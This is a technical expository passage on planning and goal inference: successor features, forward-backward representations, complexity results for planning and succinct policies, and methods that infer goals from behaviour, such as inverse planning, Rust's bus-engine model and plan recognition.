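Suppose an observer has stored two of the courier's policies and records two features, the number of moves and the number of those moves on busy streets. From the current square, the short policy goes east and takes 10 moves, six of them on busy streets. The quiet policy goes north and takes 14 moves, none on busy streets. If each move subtracts 1 from the courier's reward and a busy street subtracts another 0.5, the short policy is worth −13 and the quiet one −14, so the observer predicts east. If a busy street subtracts another 1 instead, the values become −16 and −14, and the prediction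 changes to north. The observer can update the prediction by computing one inner product for each policy and first move, without planning again.

The model then takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. Barreto and colleagues proved that this does at least as well as every stored policy if the stored values are exact. The model may still miss a better route. A 12-move route with one busy street would be worth −13 under the second set of weights, but neither stored policy takes it.

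They also proved a limit on how much the model can lose compared with the best policy for the new goal:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

Here φ_max is the size of the largest feature list, "distance" is how far the new weights are from the nearest weights for which the model has a policy, and ε is the error in the stored values. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, a distance of 0.1 and no error, the loss is at most 2, while the total reward cannot exceed 10 if the new weights have length 1. The guarantee weakens steadily as the new goal moves away from the goals the model has already planned for.

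In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding objects whose values changed 250 times. The method earned more than twice the average reward of another method that also reused old policies. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four of 12 targets also improved at reaching the other eight.

A goal can also depend on something the features leave out. If the courier wants to pass a bakery and no feature records bakeries, no choice of weights can describe the goal. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to goals the features cannot express exactly.

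### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features by hand. Their method learns about an environment without being given a goal and later produces a policy for a new goal "with no planning".

It relies on the fact that a policy's value depends only on what it leads to and how much reward that brings. Let x and y each stand for a state together with an action, and let M(x, y) be the expected number of times that the policy will reach y after x, with later visits discounted. Then Q(x) is the sum of M(x, y) r(y) over all y. The method learns two lists of d numbers, a forward list F(x, z) and a backward list B(y), whose inner product approximates M(x, y). The list z stands for the goal. Leaving aside a correction for how often each y occurs in the training data, a new goal takes only a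 few steps:

1. Compute z = Σ r(y) B(y). If the goal is to reach a single y, z is just B(y).
2. In each state, take the action for which F(x, z) · z is largest.

Each prediction for the courier requires comparing at most four inner products. The result is optimal when F and B are exact, because F(x, z) · z is then the Q-value of the policy in step 2 for the reward r. That policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it satisfies the Bellman equation's condition for an optimal policy.

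The planning happens during training, which repeatedly picks a random z and improves the policy for it. Touati and Ollivier trained each of their models with 800,000 gradient updates. In mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, models of the best size they tried reached targets about as well as methods designed for that task. The models could also avoid forbidden places or go to the nearer of two targets, although training had included neither task.

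Storing exact solutions for every possible goal takes a lot of space. The courier's town has 4,096 combinations of a square and a move, so each list in F and B needs at least 4,096 numbers to be exact. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers per list were enough for their mazes and for Ms. Pacman. With only 25, an agent in a small maze often stopped next to its target, because the shorter lists blurred neighbouring places together.

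Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that whenever the lists are too short to be exact, the predicted values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, and further training cannot fix this. They proposed a simpler method that learns the consequences of one fixed policy and then improves that policy once. Across ten test environments, it performed 24% better on average when given new goals.

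The training data also limit which goals a model can handle. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report that forward-backward models end up with a few poor policies when the data cover too little of what is possible. They trained a simulated humanoid to stay close to recordings of human movement, which made its behaviour more human-like, and it could still accept new goals. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), one model controlled a real humanoid robot, which copied dances, moved into target poses and followed simple rewards for speed or wrist height.

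### When an unfamiliar goal brings search back

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires these methods to return a policy without any further planning or learning once the goal is known. Recent work relaxes that requirement to handle unfamiliar goals. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that a model's learned features cannot reproduce exactly. The usual remedy is to choose the z whose reward is closest on average across all states. If only a few states have high rewards, this can misestimate the rewards in those states, which matter most.

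Tu and colleagues instead adjust z by gradient descent after the goal is known, so that high-reward states stand out. This raised a forward-backward model's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but lowered it from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. The adjustment is still a run-time search with an explicit objective, but it searches over a short list of numbers rather than routes and takes very little extra computation.

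Some goals, such as spending equal time in every district of a town, are not sums of rewards for individual steps. The method in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) handles such goals by storing a wide range of behaviours and searching among them when given a goal. An observer who has stored only routes to single destinations could not predict a courier with such a goal by looking up a route. The observer would have to search for a new combination of routes or accept worse predictions.

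## How hard planning is, and when a short policy exists

Premise 2 is exactly true of one kind of person: someone who always takes a best action. Suppose a predictor takes any state s and goal g and returns A(s, g), the next action of such a person. Suppose also that a simulator M(s, a) returns the state that follows when the person takes action a in state s. For the courier, the simulator is just the map. Anyone who has both can write out a complete plan from a starting state s₀:

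1. Get the first action, a₁ = A(s₀, g).
2. Get the state it leads to, s₁ = M(s₀, a₁).
3. Repeat both steps from s₁, then from s₂, and so on, and stop at the goal.

Each best move shortens the remaining route by one, even if several moves are equally good, so finding a route of T moves takes T predictions. Anyone who can plan can also predict, by making a plan and reading off its first action. If the simulator takes little compute to run, planning therefore takes at most about T times as much compute as perfect prediction.

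When chance affects the outcome, there is no fixed plan to write out, but the same procedure performs as well as the person it predicts. A program that always correctly predicts a grandmaster's next move can play chess at a grandmaster's strength.

### What planning costs

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if doubling the size of its input multiplies its running time by at most some fixed factor. Computer scientists roughly consider a problem easy if such an algorithm solves it and hard otherwise, and they call the class of easy problems P.

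Planning is in P when the input lists every state. Value iteration and linear programming were already standard methods for Markov decision processes by 1987, when *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis) proved that these problems are among the hardest in P, so many processors working at once most likely cannot solve them quickly. The same paper shows that problems without chance are much easier to split among processors. For the courier, a computer can find the best routes of up to two moves between all pairs of squares, join them into routes of up to four moves, and continue doubling. Ten rounds cover every shortest route in a town of 1,024 squares. The difference matters for neural networks because they do many calculations in parallel but have a limited number of layers.

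Few interesting problems are described by listing every state. Suppose the courier has 20 parcels for different addresses and wants the shortest round. Each address takes 10 bits, so the parcels add 200 bits to the description. But the state now has to include which parcels the courier has delivered. Each parcel doubles the number of states, so 20 parcels increase it from 1,024 to about a billion.

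STRIPS is a standard language for describing planning problems compactly. A state is a set of conditions, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change some of the conditions. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists for a problem described this way is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

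PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class. PSPACE contains the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are quick to check but may be slow to find. Whether the courier has a round of at most 200 moves is a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed round by counting. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP and NP is smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

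A plan can be far longer than the description of the problem it solves. Bäckström and Jonsson give the example of a counter with n binary digits, where each digit has one action that sets it to 1 and resets the lower digits to 0. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, so a description with 30 actions can require a plan of about a billion steps. Bylander's algorithm can decide whether a plan exists without storing the plan. It tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half in the same way. For the 30-digit counter, it needs memory for only about 30 states but takes an enormous amount of time.

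Planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE because actions can simulate the steps of a computer. Bylander turned each instruction of a machine with limited memory into an action, so a plan exists exactly when the machine's computation ends in "yes".

### Predicting a single action

A predictor only has to name the next action, not produce a billion-step plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) proved in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* that even naming the next action is hard in general.

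Bäckström and Jonsson's proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. The proof turns each formula into a planning problem in which the agent's first action commits it to showing either that the formula has a solution or that it has none. To show that there is a solution, the agent sets the variables and checks each condition. To show that there is none, it counts through every possible choice of values and points to a condition that each one breaks. Exactly one of the two first actions can lead to the goal, depending on whether the formula has a solution.

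Each of these problems has a plan, and the first action of any successful plan shows whether the formula has a solution. A predictor that always predicted this action in polynomial time would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as it always succeeds.

The result depends on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. "Hard" here therefore means taking more than polynomial time, but not necessarily exponential time.

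Little has changed in practice. OpenAI announced its own refutation in the same month, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind it does better than trying every possibility only on formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

### When no short policy exists

A hard problem can have a short answer. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, points out that the question of whether a given program ever stops has a one-bit answer, although no algorithm can find that bit for every program. Similarly, every planning domain might have a short, fast policy that is merely hard to discover. Training could then find that policy once, and each later prediction would take little computation.

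Theorists study this possibility by representing a policy as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates that takes a state as input and outputs an action. Each gate works once per prediction, so the circuit's size limits both the length of the policy and the computation it does. A short planning program can correspond to an enormous circuit because it repeats its instructions many times. These results therefore concern policies that are both short and fast. A program that searches for a plan is a short but slow policy, and one exists for every finite planning problem.

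Liberatore proved that some compactly described Markov decision processes have no optimal policy of polynomial size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes, each containing the one before, that starts with P and NP and stays within PSPACE. If it collapsed, all the classes above some level would be the same, which most theorists think unlikely.

In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues extended the result to policies far from optimal. Their proof uses a game between Arthur, who has a coin and limited time, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur that a statement is true. Every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind in which Merlin can convince Arthur of true statements but almost never of false ones. The proof turns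 this game into a decision process in which the agent plays Merlin and earns a reward if Arthur accepts.

The next-action argument also applies here, with Arthur as the simulator. If a small circuit could play Merlin well, small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE by running it against a simulated Arthur. Assuming that small circuits cannot do this, which is unproved, no small policy achieves even a modest fraction of the best possible reward, and for some problems every small policy does badly in many states.

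Bäckström and Jonsson proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no fast algorithm can use a polynomial-length hint about each planning domain to decide whether a plan exists for any given start and goal. A domain is a fixed set of conditions and actions, and finding its hint may take any amount of computation. This limits amortization, because the weights of a network trained on one domain are a hint of this kind. So even unlimited training cannot make planning fast in every domain, unless the networks can grow faster than any polynomial.

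Seeing the current state can also make prediction easier. For each size of 3SAT formula, Bäckström and Jonsson built a planning problem with only one plan, which goes through every formula of that size and determines whether each has a solution. An observer who sees the current state can immediately predict the next action, because only one is possible, but predicting the billionth action without following the earlier ones requires knowing whether a particular formula has a solution. A short program that could quickly give the action at any position in the plan could therefore be used to quickly solve any 3SAT formula of that size. Such programs cannot exist for all sizes unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable planning problem has some plan that a short program can produce quickly, one action after another.

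Planning is harder still for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding the best policy is then PSPACE-complete, even when the input lists every state. They also ruled out short descriptions of optimal policies, again under an unproved assumption, and *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) extends this result to near-optimal policies. But it also shows that when observations carry enough information about the true state, near-optimal policies have descriptions whose length grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial.

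### When a short policy does exist

The limits above come from problems that theorists built to be hard, but many familiar problems have simple policies. Bylander describes one for stacking blocks: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This works for any number of blocks, and ten blocks take at most 20 moves. Finding the shortest sequence of moves, however, is NP-hard. Predicting someone who always stacks blocks in the fewest moves may therefore take a lot of computation, while predicting someone who first puts every block on the table takes almost none.

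The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has a short policy even though its solution is long. The player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, but its whole pattern fits in a sentence: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others back on top. An observer can tell which disk moves at any step by counting how many times 2 divides the step number. At step 12, 2 divides twice, so the third-smallest disk moves.

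*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) examines the features that make a short policy possible. A relational network represents objects and the relations between them, and applies the same weights however many objects there are. The paper measures the network's breadth, the number of objects it can relate at once, and its depth, the number of layers.

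Their analysis works backward from the goal. To clear block B when block A is on top of it, the solver first clears A and then lifts A off. A problem has small width if the solver has to keep only a few finished subgoals true while working on the next. For problems of fixed width, a network of fixed breadth can carry out the whole backward search. Each layer goes one step further from the goal, so the number of layers needed is proportional to the length of the plan.

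Sometimes the network can skip the search. In the blocks example, the current state determines which block to deal with next, so the network can follow a single chain of subgoals. Mao and colleagues call the part that picks each step a "rule selector". If each rule splits a task into several subgoals, the number of layers may grow only with the logarithm of the plan's length.

No such selector exists in general for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and boxes can block each other. Mao and colleagues analysed six standard planning problems, and Sokoban was the only one that no fixed breadth could handle. A different one, in which a robot with grippers carries objects, was the only one that needed just a fixed number of layers.

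They then trained networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In the delivery task the network had to find a way through a road map, and in the blocks task it had to clear a particular block:

| Task and network | 10 cities or blocks | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 3 layers: success | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Delivery, more layers for larger maps: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
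| Blocks, 3 layers: average moves | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks, more layers for more blocks: average moves | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Both networks solved every blocks problem, because moving clear blocks to the table at random eventually works. The extra layers only made the solutions shorter, so an observer would not need them to predict someone who stacks blocks inefficiently.

### Agents who cannot solve the problem either

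Bylander starts by observing that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". This is the main reply to the hardness results, since a model of people doesn't need to solve the hard cases if nobody can.

Suppose a person chooses actions by a procedure that takes L bits to write down and t steps to run. A predictor that runs a copy of the procedure is always right, and it also needs about L bits and t steps. Prediction never needs more than this, however hard the underlying planning problem is. The next-action argument still applies, but it produces only the plan this person would follow, which may be a bad one.

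For example, a courier with 20 parcels can deliver them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. One method finds the best order in roughly 420 million steps by reusing results for smaller sets of parcels. A real courier might go to the nearest remaining address each time, which takes 210 comparisons for the whole round once the distances are known. The description "goes to the nearest address" is about as short as "takes the shortest round", and for this courier it gives more accurate predictions with less computation.

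The usual way to allow for mistakes doesn't reduce computation in this way. With optimal values, the Boltzmann formula requires Q(s, a) for every available action, and computing those values means solving the planning problem exactly. An observer who models a careless courier as a noisy version of a perfect one therefore does far more computation than the courier.

Copying the person's procedure may make L large, because people plan with brains that nobody can write down as a program, using years of experience of particular towns and customers. With little data, a perfect planner with some noise may give a learner a lower total of description length and prediction loss than a faithful model of a limited planner. People can also use computers to plan. A courier who follows a navigation app will take close to the shortest round, and the observer then has to match the app.

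A model of a limited planner can still contain search. Suppose the courier looks three moves ahead, considers up to 64 sequences of moves, and takes the first step of the one that ends nearest the destination. A predictor that runs the same search is using an explicit objective to choose among sequences, so it contains an internal optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one. The look-ahead program is much shorter than a table that could replace it, because the 24 squares within three moves can be blocked or open in about 16.8 million patterns, and the right entry also depends on where the destination lies.

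A courier who looks only one move ahead just steps onto the open neighbouring square nearest the destination, which is almost the policy model's rule of moving toward it. So the bounded-agent reply shows that a model of a person needs only roughly as much search as the person does. The model can avoid search entirely only for people who act without looking ahead.

A predictor can use a different method from the person's, sometimes one that takes less computation, but not every agent can be predicted with less computation. The time hierarchy theorem, which dates from the 1960s and relies on no unproved assumption, shows that some problems a computer can solve in a given time can't be solved substantially faster. If an agent's actions reveal the answers to such a problem, no predictor can be much faster than the agent and still be right every time.

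### Computation without search

Hardness results are about the number of steps or gates a computation needs. When they apply, every correct method has to do a lot of computation in the worst case, whether it compares plans, solves equations or does something else. They therefore support premise 2 for strong agents but are not evidence for or against premise 3.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. A state is a row of n bits. Each action flips any two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all the bits are 0. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can represent these rules with a polynomial number of gates, but it would need exponentially many to represent the value of every state.

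The value function is hard to represent because the goal is reachable only if the number of lit lamps is even. Theorists proved in the 1980s that circuits with a fixed number of layers are bad at telling odd from even. A step-by-step program can do this easily by going along the row and keeping track of a single bit, without considering any plans. The best policy is easier still, since it just switches off any two lamps that are on. A circuit with a fixed number of layers and a modest number of gates can do that, so a very simple policy can exist even when the value function is hard to represent.

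The electronic puzzle Lights Out takes more computation. It usually has 25 lit buttons in a square, and the player has to turn them all off. Pressing a button switches it and its immediate neighbours on or off. The order of presses doesn't matter and pressing a button twice has no effect, so a plan is a set of buttons, and there are about 33.6 million sets. A player could search through them, but each light gives one linear equation for which buttons to press, and ordinary elimination solves all 25 equations in several thousand steps without trying any sets. With 2,500 buttons, elimination takes billions of steps but still doesn't compare plans.

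## Planners inside systems that infer goals

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all built systems that infer goals from behaviour. Their methods are public, so anyone can check whether and when each system runs a planner.

### Inverse planning

An observer who doesn't know the courier's destination can infer it from the courier's moves. Inverse planning does this by asking how likely those moves would be for each possible destination. Baker and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

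P(goal | actions, map) ∝ P(actions | goal, map) × P(goal | map)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of each goal before the observer has seen any moves. The factor before it is the likelihood, which multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed moves:

P(actions | goal, map) = Π exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the moves b that were available at that step. The values Q depend on the goal, so the observer has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate goal, such as three problems for three possible destinations. If any of the 1,024 squares could be the destination, the observer needs 1,024 breadth-first searches, or up to 4.2 million checks.

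Suppose the courier is heading either for the destination four squares east, behind the building, or for a café due west across open ground. At β = 1, a courier heading for the eastern destination has a 79% chance of stepping north. A courier heading for the café has a 79% chance of stepping west and only an 11% chance of stepping north. If the two destinations were equally likely at first, a step north raises the probability of the eastern one to 88%.

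To predict the next move, the observer averages the predictions for the two goals, weighted by these new probabilities. From the new square, a courier going to the eastern destination has a 71% chance of moving east, and one going to the café has a 6% chance, so the overall prediction for east is 63%. This calculation reuses the solutions already computed for the inference.

Baker and colleagues compared four models of this kind with people's judgments. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw example paths and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average judgments:

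| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the model that considers only the latest move did almost as well as the best one. It failed mainly when the dot moved around a wall that had a gap in it. People then thought the dot was probably not heading for the goal it could have reached sooner through the gap, even when its latest moves fitted both goals equally well. An observer has to notice that a shorter route was available to draw that conclusion.

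Baker and colleagues implemented the latest-move model as a planning model whose goal can change after every move, so it still uses solved values to score the latest move. The near tie therefore doesn't show that people can infer goals without planning. The comparison tests whether people remember the earlier path. A rule that only checked the dot's heading might have done worse.

### The bus manager's decisions

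Economists have used the same idea since the 1980s to work out people's preferences from their choices. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher chose whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Maintenance costs rose with an engine's mileage, and replacing the engine cost several thousand dollars but reset the mileage to zero.

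Zurcher's planning problem is a Markov decision process in which the state is the mileage x. The value of each choice a is

v(x, a) = u(x, a) + γ EV(x, a)

where u is minus this month's cost and EV is the expected value of the engine's situation next month. The probability of replacing the engine is then

exp v(x, replace) / [exp v(x, keep) + exp v(x, replace)]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1, but Rust interprets the randomness as the effect of things that Zurcher knew and the statistician did not, such as a driver's report or whether a service bay was free.

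Rust wanted to find the costs that best explained Zurcher's decisions. His method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops:

1. Guess the replacement cost and how fast maintenance costs rise with mileage.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for those costs, with mileage divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles.
3. Use the solution to compute the probability of every recorded decision.
4. Adjust the guess to make the decisions more probable, and return to step 2 until no adjustment helps.

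Step 2 is a planner that runs again for every guess. On an IBM PC, it took about 60 of the 240 seconds each guess required. Most of the remaining time went to comparing the solution with about 16,000 monthly records.

The estimates explained why Zurcher replaced engines about 57,600 miles earlier on newer buses than on a group of older ones, even though each replacement cost 25% more on the newer buses. According to the model, he expected monthly maintenance costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, but by only $1.70 on the older ones.

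Rust also fitted a model of a short-sighted manager who compares only the current month's costs, which requires no planning. Over 8,156 monthly records, the forward-looking model's prediction loss was 6.4 nats (about 9 bits) lower. Both models estimate the same two costs, but the forward-looking one also needs a program to solve the Bellman equation, which would normally take far more than 9 bits to write. So the short-sighted model has the shorter total description if the observer only has to predict more months like these.

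A pure policy model was not clearly better either. Rust used the fraction of engines replaced in each of the 90 mileage bands as the prediction for that band. This reduced the loss by another 56 bits but required 88 more numbers, so each extra number saved less than one bit. Above 300,000 miles, there were so few buses in each band that a single replacement could change the predicted probability from 0 to 1.

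The planner matters more when the price of an engine changes. Rust's forward-looking and short-sighted models predict the same replacement rate for Zurcher at the actual price, but the short-sighted model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. The table of fractions can't account for a new price. Engine prices hardly changed during the period the records cover, so the records can't show which model would correctly predict Zurcher's response.

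### Estimating preferences without solving the problem

Solving the Bellman equation for every guess takes too much computation when there are many states. Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to avoid this in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. Llull applies their method to Zurcher's buses in the lecture notes *Conditional Choice Probability (CCP) estimation*, and explains that people have already solved their own problem, so their choices contain information about the values they assign to the future.

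Under Rust's formula, the logarithm of the odds of keeping an engine equals v(x, keep) − v(x, replace). The observer can therefore read this difference from how often Zurcher replaced engines at mileage x. If p(x) is that fraction, the value of having an engine at mileage x is, apart from a constant,

V(x) = v(x, replace) − ln p(x)

Every replacement produces a new engine with no miles on it, so v(x, replace) is the same at every mileage. Differences in V therefore depend only on p. If Zurcher replaces 2% of engines at one mileage and 10% at another, an engine at the first mileage is worth about 1.6 units more, which is ln(0.10/0.02). That is about $1,300 under Rust's estimates for the newer buses. The observer can calculate this without considering what will happen to either engine.

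The estimation takes three steps:

1. Calculate the fraction of engines replaced in each mileage band, and how much mileage a bus usually adds in a month.
2. Use these figures to calculate the expected future value of keeping or replacing an engine.
3. Fit the two unknown costs by ordinary logistic regression.

None of these steps solves the Bellman equation. Hotz and Miller used the approach to study married couples' decisions about contraception, including sterilization. In their model a couple's situation depended on the dates of all their children's births, which created too many states for the usual method.

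But rare choices give unreliable fractions. In a replication of Rust's study described in Llull's notes, doctoral students tried both methods on the same buses. For the newer buses, the nested fixed point algorithm estimated the maintenance-cost parameter at 5.02, with a standard error of 1.40. The Hotz–Miller method gave −4.99, with a standard error of 22.49. A negative value would mean that maintenance gets cheaper as an engine ages, but the standard error is so large that the estimate is almost uninformative. The two methods agreed closely on the replacement cost.

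The method also doesn't remove the need to plan when circumstances change. If the price of an engine doubles, the observer can put the new price into u, but the fractions p(x) still describe what Zurcher did at the old price. If a similar bus company already pays the higher price, the observer can use its fractions instead. Otherwise, as Hotz and Miller acknowledge, it seems necessary to compute the best decision rule for the new circumstances. That means solving the Bellman equation once for each new price, which the observer never had to do while learning Zurcher's preferences.

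### Recognising plans with a planner

Computer scientists call a related problem plan recognition. Older systems compared the observed actions with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a description of the available actions and a list of possible goals. In their method, a goal explains the observations if some optimal plan for it includes all the observed actions in the order they were observed. A planner can check this by finding an optimal plan for the goal, then the best plan for it that also includes the observed actions in that order. If the two plans are equally good, the goal remains a candidate.

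This test rules out the true goal as soon as the person makes one wasteful move. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore used the difference in cost to calculate a probability. Let Δ be the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations minus the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood is then

P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ))

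Suppose an observer sees the courier pass the station. Going to the bank takes 14 moves via the station and 10 by another route, so Δ is 4 and the likelihood at β = 1 is about 2%. Going to the school takes 12 moves via the station and 14 otherwise, so Δ is −2 and the likelihood is 88%. If both destinations were equally likely at first, the probability that the courier is going to the school is now 98%.

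The method needs two planner calls for each possible goal, so 20 goals require 40 calls. Any standard planner works without modification, so the recogniser gets faster as planners improve in speed. But each call may be as hard as planning in general.

The method also has trouble with irreversible mistakes. If someone uses up the only key to the door that leads to their goal, no plan that includes this action reaches the goal. The cost of reaching the goal is then infinite, so the method gives that goal a probability of zero, even though the person was trying to reach it.

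### Recognising goals from landmarks

Another approach uses landmarks, facts that must become true in every plan for a goal. If a town's river has only one bridge, being on the bridge is a landmark for every destination on the other side. In 2017, Ramon Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi proposed methods that find each goal's landmarks in advance, then score the goals by how many of their landmarks the person has reached. A second version gives more weight to landmarks that few other goals share.

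Scoring the goals only requires checking facts off a list, with no planning. The 2017 methods ran orders of magnitude faster than planner-based recognisers on standard test problems, without losing accuracy. Finding every landmark would be as hard as planning, so the methods look for the ones that are easy to find, using a simplified version of the problem in which actions never undo anything.

The method works best when different goals require different intermediate steps. In an open town, a courier can reach most squares by many routes that share only their start and end, so most destinations have no useful landmarks and the scores hardly change until the courier arrives. Landmarks are also little help in predicting the next move, because knowing that the courier must cross the bridge doesn't tell the observer how the courier will get there.

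### Modelling people who plan a little at a time

The methods described so far compare people with a planner that finds the best route or the best values. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a person who looks ahead a little, acts, and then plans again. Its algorithm is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

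The modelled person examines a limited number of states before acting. The model draws this limit at random each time they plan, and it averages about 38 states with the settings used in most of the experiments. The person searches with a noisy version of A*. Ordinary A* always continues from the state with the lowest f, the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the remaining cost. In the noisy version, the probability of continuing from a state is proportional to exp(−f / noise), so the person sometimes follows a less promising route. When they reach the limit, they carry out the partial plan they have found, and they plan again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

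The observer's side of the algorithm works like this:

1. Create a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and a partial plan. The main tests used ten for each goal.
2. After each observation, extend any plan that has run out by running the noisy search again.
3. Give more weight to hypotheses whose plans match what the person did.
4. If a few hypotheses have nearly all the weight, make copies of them and drop the weakest.

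The total weight on each goal gives its probability. A planner runs inside this system while the person is acting, but it plans only a little at a time. If a plan already covers the next step, the planner doesn't search further.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with a version of inverse planning that uses value iteration to prepare a Boltzmann policy for each goal. The table gives the average time per observed step and how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path:

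| Problem | Possible states | Short searches | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 2.55 s, 67% | 0.16 s, 92% |
| Maze with keys and gems | about 10⁵ | 0.86 s, 74% | 154 s, 33% |
| Spelling words with blocks | about 10⁵ | 4.15 s, 91% | 63.6 s, 56% |
| Attacks on computer servers | about 10³⁰ | 28.0 s, 87% | 1,069 s, 5% |

Short searches were between 15 and 180 times faster than value iteration in the three larger problems, but 16 times slower in the smallest one. The smallest problem has only 125 states, so value iteration can solve all of it in about two seconds and then look up each answer. In the maze and the server problem, value iteration had not finished after 250,000 updates, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. These poor results come from incomplete planning, so they don't show that the Boltzmann formula is wrong.

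A second comparison supports this. When the researchers focused value iteration on states in the test paths, its accuracy after three quarters of the path rose to 80% in the maze and 100% in the server problem. No real observer could do this, because it requires knowing the paths in advance.

Computing answers in advance can also save time if the observer uses them often enough. In the block problem, value iteration took 687 seconds to prepare and then 0.27 seconds per step, while short searches took 20.8 seconds to prepare and then 2.46 seconds per step. Value iteration would therefore take less total time after about 300 observed steps.

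The new algorithm had an advantage in the main tests because its own model of a limited planner had generated the imperfect paths. It did nearly as well on paths from five volunteers, ranking the right goal first in 79% of the maze problems and 73% of the block problems. In a small study with eight people, its probabilities correlated better with human judgments than those of value iteration did (0.89 against 0.51). When someone on one path turned back to fetch a second key, participants switched their guess to the right gem. The Boltzmann model still favoured the wrong one, because it treated turning back as a fairly likely random mistake.

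### When there are many possible goals

All these tests used short lists of goals, with at most 20 in the server problem. People often pursue several goals at once. If the courier may have any combination of ten errands, there are 1,023 possible combinations, and each additional errand roughly doubles the number.

Mark Blokpoel, Iris van Rooij and colleagues studied this difficulty in the model that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2007. They found that inferring the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard in general, so the model can't by itself explain how people infer goals so quickly. They then looked for features of everyday situations that would make the problem easier, such as a small number of possible goals. With three errands, an observer can check all seven combinations. But this doesn't make the planning easier, because the observer still needs to know how likely the actions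 are for each combination.

### Training a system to recognise goals

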